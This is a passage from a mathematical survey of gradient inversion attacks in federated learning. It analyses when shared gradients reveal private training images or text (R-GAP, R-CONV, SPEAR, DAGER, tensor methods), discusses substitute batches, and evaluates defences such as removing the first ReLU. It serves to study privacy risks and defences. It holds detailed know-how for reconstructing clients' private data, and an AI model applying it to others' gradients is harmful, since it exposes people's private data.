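| 6, 5 (stride 2), 3 | −2,772 | 1,989 | 0.426 | 0.0610 |
| 16, 6 (stride 2), 32 | −6,211 | −192 | 0.218 | 0.0139 |

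The last network should be the safest according to c(M), yet gradient matching did better on it than on any other. Its second layer has 12,544 unknowns and 9,316 too few equations to determine them, but the first layer produces those 12,544 values from only 3,072 pixels, which supplies 9,472 virtual constraints. The three networks with a negative index also have the lowest gradient matching errors. Chen and Campbell acknowledge that their metric does not strictly track reconstruction quality. Two images per network is weak evidence, but it favours counting virtual constraints.

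In the two networks with c(M) = 0, every convolutional layer has full rank, and the input to the final fully connected layer can be computed from that layer's gradient because the layer has a bias. The gradient therefore determines both test images, and R-GAP recovered them almost perfectly. So Chen and Campbell's remark that the map is "far from being injective in general" cannot apply to every convolutional network.

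Neither measure accounts for stability. When Chen and Campbell trained the two networks with three convolutional layers before attacking them, c(M) did not change, but the hybrid's error rose from 0.061 to 0.345 on one and from 0.014 to 0.029 on the other. They suggest that trained networks produce smaller and less varied gradients.

### Recovering the input from gradient constraints alone

Zhu and Blaschko stress that the early layers of a convolutional network have far fewer gradient constraints than weight constraints. Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *R-CONV*, point out that the reverse is true deeper in the network, where the feature maps are small and the filters many. Because a filter's sensitivities are the same for all input channels, the attacker can solve for each channel separately. Recovering an input channel of H by W values takes about HW/K² filters of K by K weights,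 provided that the resulting equations are independent. For a 32 by 32 channel and 5 by 5 filters, that is 41 filters.

This approach works with ReLU because it needs only the slope of the activation function at each output. Eltaras and colleagues reduced the last convolutional layer of one of the R-GAP test networks from 128 filters to 3 and still recovered CIFAR-10 images with an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

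Larger images make the requirement hard to meet. A channel of 112 by 112 pixels needs about 500 filters of 5 by 5 in the first layer. In their later work, Eltaras and colleagues therefore use gradient constraints for the last two convolutional layers and weight constraints for the first two. This requires an activation function that the attacker can invert. The results were nearly perfect at 64 by 64 pixels and somewhat worse at 112 by 112. Bouros and Liavas avoid the problem by applying their constraints only to fully connected layers. For convolutional networks, they recover the input of the first fully connected layer and leave reconstructing the image to a separate inversion step.

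### Images that differ only in position

In some architectures, many images produce the same gradient, no matter how many filters the network has. At the edge of an image, a filter extends past the last pixel, and the layer has to fill in the missing values. Most networks use zeros, but circular padding uses values from the opposite edge, as if the image wrapped around.

If an image is shifted by one pixel, horizontally or vertically, and the pixels that drop off move to the opposite edge, the outputs of every convolutional layer with circular padding and a stride of 1 shift the same way. If the network then averages each channel over all positions, its prediction does not change. Each weight's derivative is a sum over positions, so the shift only reorders its terms. A 32 by 32 image therefore has the same gradient as its 1,023 shifted copies.

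Geiping and colleagues compared such a circularly padded network with a conventional one that uses zero padding. They recovered a good copy of the image from the conventional network, but only separate pieces of the object from the circular one, with no way to tell where it had been. They conclude that zero padding is a privacy risk because the zeros at the border reveal positions. Circular padding gives limited protection, however, because an attacker can still recover a face without knowing where it was in the photograph.

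### Attention layers

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, also share weights. A vision transformer turns each of the p patches of an image into a vector z_i of c numbers and multiplies every vector by the same three matrices, Q, K and V. The derivative for each matrix is therefore a sum of contributions from all patches.

Lu and colleagues prove that an attacker can still recover the vectors if the derivative of the loss with respect to each of them, g_i, is known. By the chain rule,

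Σ_i g_i z_iᵀ = Qᵀ(∂ℓ/∂Q) + Kᵀ(∂ℓ/∂K) + Vᵀ(∂ℓ/∂V)

The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, so this is a linear system with c² equations for pc unknowns. Lu and colleagues argue that it is solvable because c is usually much larger than p. But the solution is unique only if the vectors g_i are linearly independent. This requires c to be at least p, but having c at least p does not guarantee it. In their experiments, reducing c to half the number of patches protected the image.

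The derivatives g_i are available if the model learns its position embedding. Since the model adds this embedding to the patch vectors, the loss has the same derivative with respect to both, and the client sends the embedding's derivative. This works only if the sum goes straight into the attention layer. The theorem of Lu and colleagues does not cover the standard vision transformer, which normalises the sum first and adds a skip connection, so they had to search for the image in that case.

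*DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that recovers text exactly from a transformer's gradients. It uses the attention gradients to check which entries of a known vocabulary occur in the input, so it relies on the vocabulary being finite as well as on the gradient equations.

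## Batches that share one gradient

Clients usually train on several examples at once and send only the average of their gradients. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Oriented Deep Leakage from Gradients via Linear Equation Solver*, remark that splitting this average back into single gradients looks almost as hopeless as recovering several numbers from their sum. But a gradient has many entries, and each entry weights the examples differently, so a small batch can still leak a great deal. However, if a network starts with a fully connected layer that has fewer neurons than the input has values, any batch with more examples than that layer has neurons shares its gradient with infinitely many other batches.

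### What an averaged gradient reveals

Let x_i be the i-th input in the batch and s_ij the sensitivity of first-layer neuron j for that input. For each neuron j, the client sends

weight derivatives: (1/b) · Σ_i s_ij·x_i
bias derivative: (1/b) · Σ_i s_ij

With a single input, dividing the weight derivatives by the bias derivative gives the input. With a batch, it gives a weighted average of the inputs. The weights add up to 1, but some may be negative because sensitivities can have either sign. Suppose the batch contains (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and a neuron's sensitivities for them are −0.4 and 0.1. The ratio is then 4/3 of the first input minus 1/3 of the second, or about (0.07, 0.63, 1.10). This matches neither input, and its last value is above the pixel range of 0 to 1. A neuron that is equally sensitive to both inputs gives their midpoint, (0.4, 0.3, 0.6).

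Both ratios lie on the straight line through the two inputs, so the attacker knows this line. Bouros and Liavas prove that, in general, the ratios lie in the affine hull of the layer's inputs, the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains all the inputs. The first layer's gradient does not show where in that space the inputs are. With two inputs, for example, any two different points on the line could have produced the same ratios with other sensitivities.

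Let S be the matrix of sensitivities, with one row per neuron and one column per input, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The first layer's weight gradient is then (1/b)·S·X. *SPEAR* (2024), which presents an attack that recovers whole batches exactly, and its successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), both build on this product. Because S has only b columns, the rank of the weight gradient is at most b. Each row of the gradient is a linear combination of the inputs, so it lies in their span. If the rank equals b, the rows generate the whole span, so the attacker can compute it from the gradient. The rank equals b only if the inputs are linearly independent and the columns of S are too, and the latter requires at least b neurons. Bouros and Liavas add that the attacker can then usually read the batch size from the rank, as long as the gradient contains no noise.

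For eight MNIST digits, knowing the span reduces the unknowns from 6,272 pixel values to 64 coefficients, eight per image. The bias derivatives narrow the span to the affine hull, leaving seven coefficients per image, or 56. *SPEAR* expresses the remaining uncertainty as a matrix. If an attacker splits the weight gradient into any two factors of the right size, exactly one invertible b × b matrix turns them into the true sensitivities and inputs. The split does not identify that matrix, so the attack in *SPEAR* uses the zeros that ReLU produces in S to find it.

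If the batch has more inputs than the first layer has neurons, the gradient's rows no longer fill the span of the inputs. *GRAIN* (2025), which presents an attack on graph neural networks, shows that when the inputs are linearly independent, an input lies in the span of the gradient's rows if and only if its column of S is not a linear combination of the other columns. With 16 inputs and ten neurons, S has 16 columns of ten numbers each, so typically every column is a combination of the others, and an attacker who searched the span of the gradient's rows would find none of the inputs.

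### Changing the inputs but not the gradient

Suppose someone replaces each input x_i with x_i + δ_i and keeps the labels. The entire gradient stays the same if the changes satisfy these equations, where w_j is the list of neuron j's weights:

w_j · δ_i = 0 for every neuron j and every input i
Σ_i s_ij·δ_i = 0 for every neuron j

The equations w_j · δ_i = 0 keep all first-layer outputs unchanged. The sensitivities and the later layers' gradients therefore stay the same, however many parameters those layers have, as with a convolutional first layer whose rank is too low. The first layer's bias derivatives also stay the same because they are averages of its sensitivities. Only the first layer's weight derivatives depend directly on the inputs. They change by (1/b)·Σ_i s_ij·δ_i, which is zero because the weighted changes cancel.

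The proof works for any activation function. The changes are easy to find because the fixed outputs make the sensitivities constant and all the equations linear.

A batch of two inputs with two pixels each is enough to show the effect. The network has one hidden ReLU neuron, which adds the two pixels, and an output neuron that passes the sum on unchanged. Both biases are zero, both labels are 1, and the loss is ½(f − 1)². The inputs (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7) give predictions of 0.8 and 0.9, so the hidden neuron's sensitivities are −0.2 and −0.1. To keep the outputs fixed, one pixel in each input must lose whatever the other gains. For the changes, weighted by these sensitivities, to cancel in the gradient, the change to the second input must be −2 times the change to the first.

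| Change to first input | First input | Second input | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.8, 0.9 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.9) | 0.8, 0.9 |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8, 0.9 |

In all three batches, the hidden neuron has weight derivatives of −0.06 and −0.065 and a bias derivative of −0.15. The output neuron has a weight derivative of −0.125 and a bias derivative of −0.15. All the changes in between give the same gradient, so infinitely many batches share it. Counting equations and unknowns would not have revealed this, since the gradient has five entries and the batch has only four unknown pixel values.

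### How much freedom remains

Let d₁ be the number of neurons in the first layer. Each change δ_i must be orthogonal to d₁ lists of weights, which leaves at least d − d₁ independent directions for it. The inputs can move along each of these directions by different amounts, but the amounts must satisfy one equation per neuron, which leaves at least b − d₁ independent choices. If d and b are both larger than d₁, the number of free directions for the whole batch is therefore at least

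(d − d₁)(b − d₁)

For 16 images of 784 pixels each and a first layer of ten neurons, the formula gives (784 − 10) × (16 − 10) = 4,644 free directions in a space of 12,544 pixel values.

If this layer feeds directly into ten outputs, the gradient has 7,960 entries, fewer than the number of unknowns, so it cannot determine the batch uniquely. Adding a second hidden layer of 512 neurons raises the number of entries to 18,612, well above the number of unknowns, but the same 4,644 directions remain free. The result also lowers the limit for the digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues, which was 254 images with known labels based on counting equations and unknowns. The classifier's first layer has only 200 neurons, so a batch of 201 images has 584 free directions.

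An input can change without affecting the gradient only if its column of S is a combination of the other columns, which is the negation of the condition in *GRAIN*. So if the inputs are linearly independent and the first layer is narrower than the input, every input either lies in the span of the gradient's rows or can change in this way.

### Substitute batches

In *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that different batches can share one gradient in fully connected ReLU networks. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the first layer is narrower than the input, that the batch has more inputs than the first layer has neurons, and that the first layer has no exclusively activated neuron, meaning one that is active for exactly one input in the batch. Under these assumptions, there is a linear space of changes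 to the batch that leave the gradient unchanged.

Showing only that the batch is not unique does not require the assumption about exclusively activated neurons. A neuron activated by only one input does fix that input, because changes to other inputs cannot cancel its effect on the neuron's weight derivatives. But removing the fixed inputs also removes at least as many neurons from the cancellation equations, so the remaining inputs still outnumber the remaining neurons, and some of those inputs can change without changing the gradient.

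To demonstrate the theorem, Pan and colleagues used batches of eight images from OrganMNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale medical images in 11 classes. The network's first layer had seven neurons and its second had 512. They changed the images as much as the theorem allowed, which made almost all of them unrecognisable. The gradients of the original and altered batches differed by about 10⁻⁸.

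This gradient has 15,234 entries for only 6,272 unknown pixel values, so the loss of uniqueness comes entirely from the narrow first layer, which leaves at least 777 free directions. If S has rank 7, the seven cancellation equations fix the amounts for the eight images up to a common factor, so all eight images change by the same pattern, each multiplied by its own number. Pan and colleagues also calculated that, with a first layer of ten neurons, a pixel could change by as much as 0.5 when the values must stay between −1 and 1.

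Suliman and colleagues reached the same construction in their work on data forging. Their Proposition 2 does not require ReLU or any condition on which neurons are active. It guarantees infinitely many substitute batches with the same labels if

d·b > d₁·(d + b)

To build a batch with the same gradient, they start with arbitrary changes to the original and remove the part of those changes that violates the equations. For a network with eight hidden neurons, they altered 32 MNIST digits and obtained a gradient within about 10⁻⁷ of the original. They consider errors of this size indistinguishable from ordinary computation errors. When they repeated the training steps of a small digit classifier, the results differed by up to about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one.

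Their condition is slightly stricter than b > d₁ because it counts some equations twice. They compare d·b unknowns with d₁·b equations for the unchanged outputs and d₁·d for the cancelling changes. For any pair of neurons j and k, however, multiplying the equations w_j · δ_i = 0 by s_ik and adding them up over the inputs gives

Σ_i s_ik·(w_j · δ_i) = 0

Taking neuron k's cancellation equations and combining them with the weights w_j gives exactly the same equation. One equation is therefore redundant for each of the d₁² pairs, just as a convolutional layer with F filters has F² redundant equations. Subtracting the redundant ones leaves d·b − d₁·d − d₁·b + d₁² free directions, which equals (d − d₁)(b − d₁). The two conditions give these minimum batch sizes for images of 784 pixels:

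| Neurons in the first layer | Smallest batch with b > d₁ | Smallest batch under Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 51 | 54 |
| 100 | 101 | 115 |
| 200 | 201 | 269 |
| 400 | 401 | 817 |

The difference is negligible for narrow layers but matters for wider ones. For the digit classifier with 200 first-layer neurons, Proposition 2 applies only to batches of at least 269 images, but counting already rules out uniqueness at a smaller batch size.

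Substitute batches can also have different labels. For networks with a single layer of weights, no biases and a softmax output, Suliman and colleagues show that if the batch size exceeds the rank of the gradient, infinitely many other batches have the same gradient (Proposition 3). They choose a new matrix of output sensitivities rather than adjusting the original inputs, then solve a linear system for inputs that produce the observed gradient and calculate the labels that fit. Each example's output sensitivities add up to zero, so with ten classes the rank is at most 9 and the result covers every batch of ten or more. But the calculated labels are arbitrary lists of numbers, not one-hot labels.

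Neither method guarantees that the new inputs are valid images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so these results concern batches of real numbers.

### Where the construction gives nothing

If the first layer has at least as many neurons as the input has values, its outputs normally determine the input, so the input cannot change while the outputs stay fixed. If the batch has no more examples than the first layer has neurons, the columns of S are normally linearly independent, so the changes can cancel only if they are all zero. In both cases the construction fails to produce a second batch, but this does not prove that the true batch is the only one.

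Two batches can share a gradient even though their first-layer outputs differ. For example, in a two-class ReLU network, a single image can have the same gradient as a rescaled copy of itself, although changing the image's brightness changes every first-layer output.

There are also exceptions, because the number of free directions depends on the ranks of the matrices, not on the layer's width. An example is a two-class network with a single output and one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons. An image's sensitivities in the hidden layer are the output weights of its active neurons, multiplied by the slope of the loss for that image. If two images activate the same neurons, their columns of S are multiples of each other, so S has rank 1. The pair then has at least 584 free directions, although the batch is a hundred times smaller than the layer. Two images rarely activate the same neurons in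 a wide ReLU layer, but they always do in a network without activation functions, because every neuron is active.

ReLU also makes a wide first layer less effective at ensuring uniqueness. Only the active neurons' outputs have to stay fixed, because a ReLU output of zero gives no equation for the input. Suppose the images have 784 pixels and the first layer has 1,000 neurons, of which each image activates 500. Each image can then change in at least 284 directions. There are at most 784,000 cancellation equations, so a batch of 2,761 images has more free directions than equations, and some nonzero change satisfies them all. If the change is small enough, no inactive neuron switches on and the gradient stays the same, whatever layers follow.

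Pan and colleagues prove that a batch can be recovered from a ReLU network's gradient if every image has enough exclusively activated neurons in every layer. They describe the cases between that condition and Theorem 2 as an open problem. The dimension count settles the cases where the first layer is narrower than the input and the batch has more images than that layer has neurons. These batches lack a unique solution, whichever neurons are active. Smaller batches without enough exclusively activated neurons need a different argument.

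### Dropping the first ReLU as a defence

Pan and colleagues based a defence on Theorem 2. If the network's designer removes the ReLU after the first layer, every input activates every neuron in that layer, so a batch of two or more cannot have an exclusively activated neuron. The theorem then applies to any batch with more inputs than the first layer has neurons, provided that layer is narrower than the input.

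They argue that the change is needed because the images in a batch rarely activate the same set of neurons. Theorem 2 requires only that no neuron be active for exactly one image, which is much more common. If each of seven neurons were active for each of eight images with probability one half, independently, about 80 per cent of batches would meet this requirement. The batch lacks a unique solution even with the ReLU. Removing the ReLU only prevents a neuron from exposing one particular image, so that in general all the images in the batch can change.

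Pan and colleagues point out that removing the ReLU is different from merging the first two layers into one. With 784 inputs, seven neurons in the first layer and 512 in the second, the two weight matrices have 9,072 entries in total. A single matrix from the inputs to the second layer would have 401,408 entries, and the narrow layer that causes the loss of uniqueness would be gone.

To test the defence, they ran the gradient matching attack of Geiping and colleagues on 100 random batches for each network. On RetinaMNIST, a set of medical eye images, they measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for closer matches. Inserting a seven-neuron ReLU layer in front of a 512-neuron layer barely changed the score, but removing the ReLU from the inserted layer lowered it by 20 per cent. Clipping the gradients and adding random noise worked slightly better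 than removing the ReLU, and doing all three worked better still.

This is weak evidence that the loss of uniqueness stopped the attack. The scores on RetinaMNIST were below 10 even without a defence, which corresponds to a mean squared error above 0.1, so the attack was already doing badly. The inserted ReLU layer also made batches of eight non-unique without noticeably lowering the score. The search may instead have become harder without the ReLU.

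Removing the first ReLU appears to cause almost no loss of accuracy in Pan and colleagues' tests on three medical image collections, which used first layers of 1 to 64 neurons. But the guarantee holds only for batches larger than the first layer, so a client that trains on 32 images at a time needs a first layer of at most 31 neurons. A client that trains on one image at a time has no protection, because the ratio of weight to bias derivatives still gives the image.

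## What the activation function must supply

Widening the first layer rules out the substitute batches of the last section, but it does not guarantee a unique solution. With some activation functions, batches share a gradient at any width. Wang and colleagues studied this in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases:

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x) + … + a_m·σ(w_m·x)

Here σ is the activation function, w_j is the list of weights of neuron j, and a_j is the weight that the output gives to that neuron. With the loss ½(f − y)², the slope of the loss is the residual r = f(x) − y. The client sends two kinds of entries for each neuron:

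output weight: (1/b) · Σ_i r_i·σ(w_j·x_i)
hidden weights: (1/b) · Σ_i r_i·a_j·σ′(w_j·x_i)·x_i

### Linear and quadratic activations

If σ(t) = t, the output-weight derivative is (1/b)·w_j·v and the hidden-weight derivatives are (1/b)·a_j·v, where v = Σ_i r_i·x_i. The gradient depends on the batch only through v, the sum of the inputs weighted by their residuals. For eight MNIST digits with known labels, v has 784 entries, while the batch has 6,272 unknown pixels. A typical batch therefore belongs to a family of batches with the same gradient, and that family has at least 5,488 dimensions however many neurons the network has. The gradient of a linear network with several outputs reveals one such sum per output.

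With a quadratic activation, σ(t) = t², the derivatives are (1/b)·w_jᵀQw_j and (2/b)·a_j·Qw_j, where

Q = Σ_i r_i·x_i·x_iᵀ

The outer product x·xᵀ is the square table of all products of two entries of x. Q is a weighted sum of these tables, and the gradient again depends on the batch only through Q.

Different batches can have the same Q. A network with two quadratic neurons, whose weights are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and whose output weights are both 1, predicts p² + (p + q)² for an input (p, q). The table compares two perpendicular inputs of length 1 with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees.

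| | Inputs | Predictions | Labels | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Rotated pair | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

Each pair's outer products add up to the identity matrix. Both pairs give output-weight derivatives of 0.5 and 1 and hidden-weight derivatives of (1, 0) and (1, 1). The gradients also match for any other rotation angle and any number of additional neurons, as long as the labels keep both residuals at 1. Unlike the substitute batches of the last section, the rotated pair has different first-layer outputs from the original pair.

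Labels such as 1.5 and −0.5 can occur in regression but not in classification. Even with known labels, the batch is not unique. Q is a symmetric matrix of rank at most b, and such matrices form a set of bd − b(b − 1)/2 dimensions. The batch has bd unknown input values, so a typical batch of up to d inputs with known labels belongs to a family of at least b(b − 1)/2 dimensions (28 for eight images).

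Biases on the hidden neurons help a little. With their derivatives, the gradient also determines the sum of the residuals and the residual-weighted sum of the inputs. The weighted sum distinguishes the two pairs in the table, since it is (1, 1) for the original and (0, 1.41) for the rotated pair. But other batches still match the original pair exactly in all three sums, such as (4/7, 3/7) with a residual of 1.96 and (−3, 4) with a residual of 0.04.

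### The third-order sum

With a cubic activation, σ(t) = t³, the gradient depends on the batch through a sum of triple products:

T = Σ_i r_i · x_i ⊗ x_i ⊗ x_i

The symbol ⊗ extends the outer product to three factors, so T is a d × d × d array, called a third-order tensor. Its entry (k, l, n) is the sum of r_i times the k-th, l-th and n-th values of x_i. With both residuals again equal to 1, T distinguishes the two pairs that Q cannot:

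| Entry | Original pair | Rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Q, entry (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Q, entry (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Q, entry (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| T, entry (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| T, entry (1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.71 |
| T, entry (1, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| T, entry (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 0.71 |

The difference appears in the gradient. For a cubic neuron with weights (1, 0), the derivative with respect to the output weight is 0.5 for the original pair and 0 for the rotated one.

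T determines the inputs because an attacker can turn it into many different matrices. Multiplying T along one index by a vector v gives

Σ_i r_i·(v·x_i)·x_i·x_iᵀ

This has the same form as Q, but the choice of v changes the weight of each input. For the original pair, v = (1, 2) gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2. Its only eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning, are the two inputs. Q is the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector and Q cannot single out the inputs.

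If the inputs are not perpendicular, the attacker needs two such matrices, A and B, from two random vectors v and v′. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that two are enough. Within the span of the inputs, the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are the ratios (v′·x_i)/(v·x_i), which almost always differ from one another. Each eigenvector is perpendicular to all the inputs except one, so together the eigenvectors determine the direction of every input. The proof requires the inputs to be linearly independent, which limits the batch to at most d examples. J. B. Kruskal proved in 1977 that decompositions of this kind are unique.

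The length of an input is still undetermined, because doubling x_i and dividing r_i by eight leaves T unchanged. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every input has length 1.

### Estimating the sum from random weights

The gradient of a ReLU or tanh network does not contain T directly. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues set every output weight to 1/m and draw every hidden weight independently from the standard normal distribution. The prediction is then an average over many random neurons, so a wide network gives nearly the same prediction for every input of length 1. The residual therefore depends almost entirely on the label.

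Apart from the factor 1/b, the m output-weight derivatives are then approximate values of a single function,

g(w) = Σ_i r_i·σ(w·x_i)

at the m points w₁, …, w_m, all of which the server knows. This function is itself a small neural network with one hidden neuron per private example. The inputs x_i are its hidden weights and the residuals are its output weights. Recovering the batch thus amounts to learning the weights of this network from m observations. The method comes from *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017), in which Zhong and colleagues recover the unknown weights of a network from its outputs on random inputs.

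The link between the values of g and the tensor is Stein's lemma. For a standard normal variable Z, with E denoting the average and g⁽ᵖ⁾ the p-th derivative,

E[g(Z)·H_p(Z)] = E[g⁽ᵖ⁾(Z)]

H_p is a fixed polynomial, with H₂(z) = z² − 1 and H₃(z) = z³ − 3z. For g(z) = z³ and p = 3, the left side is E[Z⁶] − 3E[Z⁴] = 15 − 9 = 6, which is also the third derivative of z³. The lemma gives the average derivative of a function from its values alone.

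The attack then has four steps:

1. Multiply each output-weight derivative by the d × d × d version of H₃(w_j) and average over the neurons. By Stein's lemma, the result is close to λ·T, where λ = E[σ‴(Z)]. The factor λ is the same for every input because w·x_i has the same distribution for every x_i of length 1.
2. Do the same with H₂ to obtain an estimate of Q, and use it to find the span of the inputs.
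3. Restrict the tensor to that span, which shrinks it from d × d × d to b × b × b.
4. Decompose the small tensor into inputs and residuals, and calculate the labels from the residuals.

Some activations need an average derivative of a different order. The average third derivative of ReLU is zero because ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2 and |t| is symmetric about zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use the fourth-order version, where the factor is −1/√(2π), and multiply the resulting array by a fixed vector to reduce it to third order. They derive the matrix for step 2 from the third-order tensor for tanh and sigmoid, because the average second derivative of those functions is zero.

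Their theorem therefore requires two nonzero averages, one at order two or three for the matrix and one at order three or four for the tensor. It also requires that the slope of σ never exceed 1. The size of the averages matters too, since the width the theorem demands grows with one over the square of the smaller one. Calculating them from their definitions gives:

| Activation | Orders used | Smaller average | Factor in the required width |
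|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 and 4 | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| tanh | 3 | 0.36 | 7.6 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 0.062 | about 260 |
| Linear or quadratic | none available | 0 | no width is enough |

Sigmoid does so badly because it is almost a straight line over the range in which most values of w·x fall.

The theorem does not cover activations whose third and fourth averages are both zero, but a fifth-order version of the attack might still work for them. Going to a higher order never helps only if σ is a polynomial of degree two or less. This is because, by Stein's lemma, the averages are the coefficients of σ when it is written as a sum of the polynomials H_p, and only polynomials of degree two or less have all their coefficients from the third onwards equal to zero.

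### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem, Theorem 5.1, concerns labels of 1 and −1 and linearly independent inputs of length 1. Let c be the smaller average from the table and π the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs, which is 1 if the inputs are perpendicular and approaches 0 as they become linearly dependent. If the batch size is at most of order d^(1/4) and the width m is at least of order d/(c²π⁴), the attack recovers all the labels with high probability. The root-mean-square error of the recovered inputs is at most of order

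√(d/m) / (c·π²)

These orders hide constants, logarithms and powers of the batch size.

Ignoring the hidden factors, the batch-size limit d^(1/4) is about 5 for MNIST digits, 7 for CIFAR-10 images and 20 for 224-by-224-pixel colour images. The limit comes from comparing two errors in the proof. Finding the span of the inputs adds an error of order b√(d/m), and decomposing the tensor adds one of order b³/√m, which is smaller when b is below d^(1/4). The tensor still determines larger batches of independent inputs, and the attack should work for them if the network is wide enough.

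The width requirement is harder to meet. For an error of 0.1 on an MNIST digit scaled to length 1, √(784/m) must be at most 0.1, so the width m must be at least 78,400. The factor for ReLU raises this to about 490,000. Similar inputs require even more width. For two inputs with cosine similarity 0.9 (1 means the same direction), π² is 0.1, so the required width is a hundred times greater than for perpendicular inputs. Counting equations and unknowns suggests that a width slightly above b might be enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between this width and the one they require, but do not resolve it.

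The theorem also does not prove that the gradient map is injective at any given width. It guarantees, with high probability, approximate recovery of a batch that is fixed before the server draws the weights, and the error shrinks as the network grows. If two such batches meet the assumptions, then with high probability they share a gradient only if they lie within twice the error bound of each other. But the theorem does not rule out that, for the weights actually drawn, a batch far from the true one has the same gradient.

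Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, prove that if the client adds random noise of standard deviation s to the gradient, no method can guarantee an error below order s√(d/m). They describe this lower bound as matching the upper bound in its dependence on d and m. However, the lower bound is zero when the gradient is exact, so it does not show that the attack's error is unavoidable in that case. That error may come from averaging over a finite number of neurons rather than from any ambiguity in the gradient.

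### Exact recovery with polynomial activations

For cubic activations, the ambiguity does disappear at finite width. The hidden-weight derivatives of neuron j are 3a_j/b times the vector

F(w_j) = Σ_i r_i·(w_j·x_i)²·x_i

Each of the d entries of F(w) is a quadratic polynomial in w with d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. If the network has at least that many neurons with random weights and nonzero output weights, the observed values determine all the coefficients. The coefficients determine T, which determines any batch of linearly independent inputs of length 1, up to order and sign. The condition involves only the weights, so the same weights work for every such batch. For MNIST, 307,720 neurons are enough, but probably far more than necessary.

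This argument adapts a proof that Shen and colleagues wrote for a different problem, recovering data from the weights of a fully trained network without any gradient. For certain networks and losses, long training on data that the network can separate drives the weights towards a direction that satisfies

θ = Σ_i λ_i·y_i·∇f(x_i; θ)

This is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions from optimisation theory. The multipliers λ_i are zero except for the examples closest to the decision boundary, called the margin examples. The trained weights are therefore a weighted sum of the margin examples' gradients, much like a client's update. Shen and colleagues find the same division between activations. Linear and quadratic networks reveal only the first-order and second-order sums, while power activations of degree three or higher can determine the margin examples.

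Their Theorem 4.1 applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because it covers only training sets of exactly d examples, all of them on the margin. It requires the trained neurons to determine every coefficient of the polynomial, which is possible only if their weights span the whole input space. Under the KKT condition, every neuron's weights are a combination of the margin examples, so there must be at least d of these. The theorem also assumes that the examples are linearly independent, so there can be at most d. A version restricted to the subspace that the margin examples span might need only n(n + 1)/2 cubic neurons for n examples. The argument for client gradients uses random weights, which are not confined to that subspace.

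Shen and colleagues extend the result to other polynomials of degree three or more, because long training makes the highest power dominate. They also tested an improved search method on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons trained on 100 or 500 images, but these experiments do not test the theorem.

### Inputs that differ only in sign

The recovery results do not account for one ambiguity. If a network has no biases and its activation is odd, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), as with tanh and t³, then the examples (x, y) and (−x, −y) produce the same gradient. Negating the input and its label reverses the sign of the prediction and therefore of the residual. The output-weight derivative is the product of the residual and σ(w_j·x), which both change sign, so it stays the same. In the hidden-weight derivatives, the residual and the input change sign while σ′(w_j·x) does not, so these also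 stay the same.

Each example in the batch can change sign independently, so 2ᵇ batches share every gradient. They all satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 5.1, since the inputs keep their length and the labels remain 1 or −1. The theorem's claim to recover both the inputs and the labels is therefore false for tanh in the network as defined, at any width. The attack can recover each example only up to a joint change of sign in its input and label.

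The same gap affects Theorem 4.1, in which Shen and colleagues claim that the data can be recovered exactly except for its order. With an odd-power activation, (x, y) and (−x, −y) are interchangeable, and with an even power, x and −x always give the same prediction.

Other activations avoid the sign ambiguity if they combine odd and even parts. With ReLU, the fourth-order tensor gives the directions and residuals, and the linear part then gives the weighted sum of the inputs, which determines the signs. Wang and colleagues group sigmoid with the odd functions, but it is odd only after subtracting one half, and that constant makes the sign recoverable when the labels are 1 and −1. For tanh, a trained bias removes the ambiguity even if the bias is zero, because the gradient with respect to the bias changes sign along with the residual.

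Adding a constant to the output can also reveal the sign of the input. If the constant is large, all residuals are positive whether the label is 1 or −1, so the sign of each term in the tensor shows the sign of the input. Wang and colleagues propose adding a constant for a different reason, to keep residuals from being too close to zero.

### Experiments with two inputs

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on batches of two artificial inputs, (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …), with labels 1 and −1. The network had 5,000 hidden neurons, and they varied the length of the input vectors. They first tried the activation t² + t³. The reconstruction errors were small, and smaller when they estimated the tensor from the hidden-weight derivatives than from the output-weight derivatives. The errors were also small with tanh and sigmoid.

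These tests are easy cases. The inputs are perpendicular, so π has its best possible value of 1, and the batch is the smallest that requires separating inputs. The function t² + t³ violates the theorem's limit on the slope, so these results are not strictly a test of the theorem.

The experiments added a constant of 30 to the residuals, which was necessary with the activation t² + t³. A wide random network with that activation predicts about 1 for any input of length 1, and the first example's label is 1. Without the constant, the first example's residual would be near zero, so the example would contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

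Wang and colleagues also reconstructed pairs of MNIST digits at several widths, again with the activation t² + t³. They did not report a test with ReLU, the most common of the activations their theorem covers.

### Deeper and trained networks

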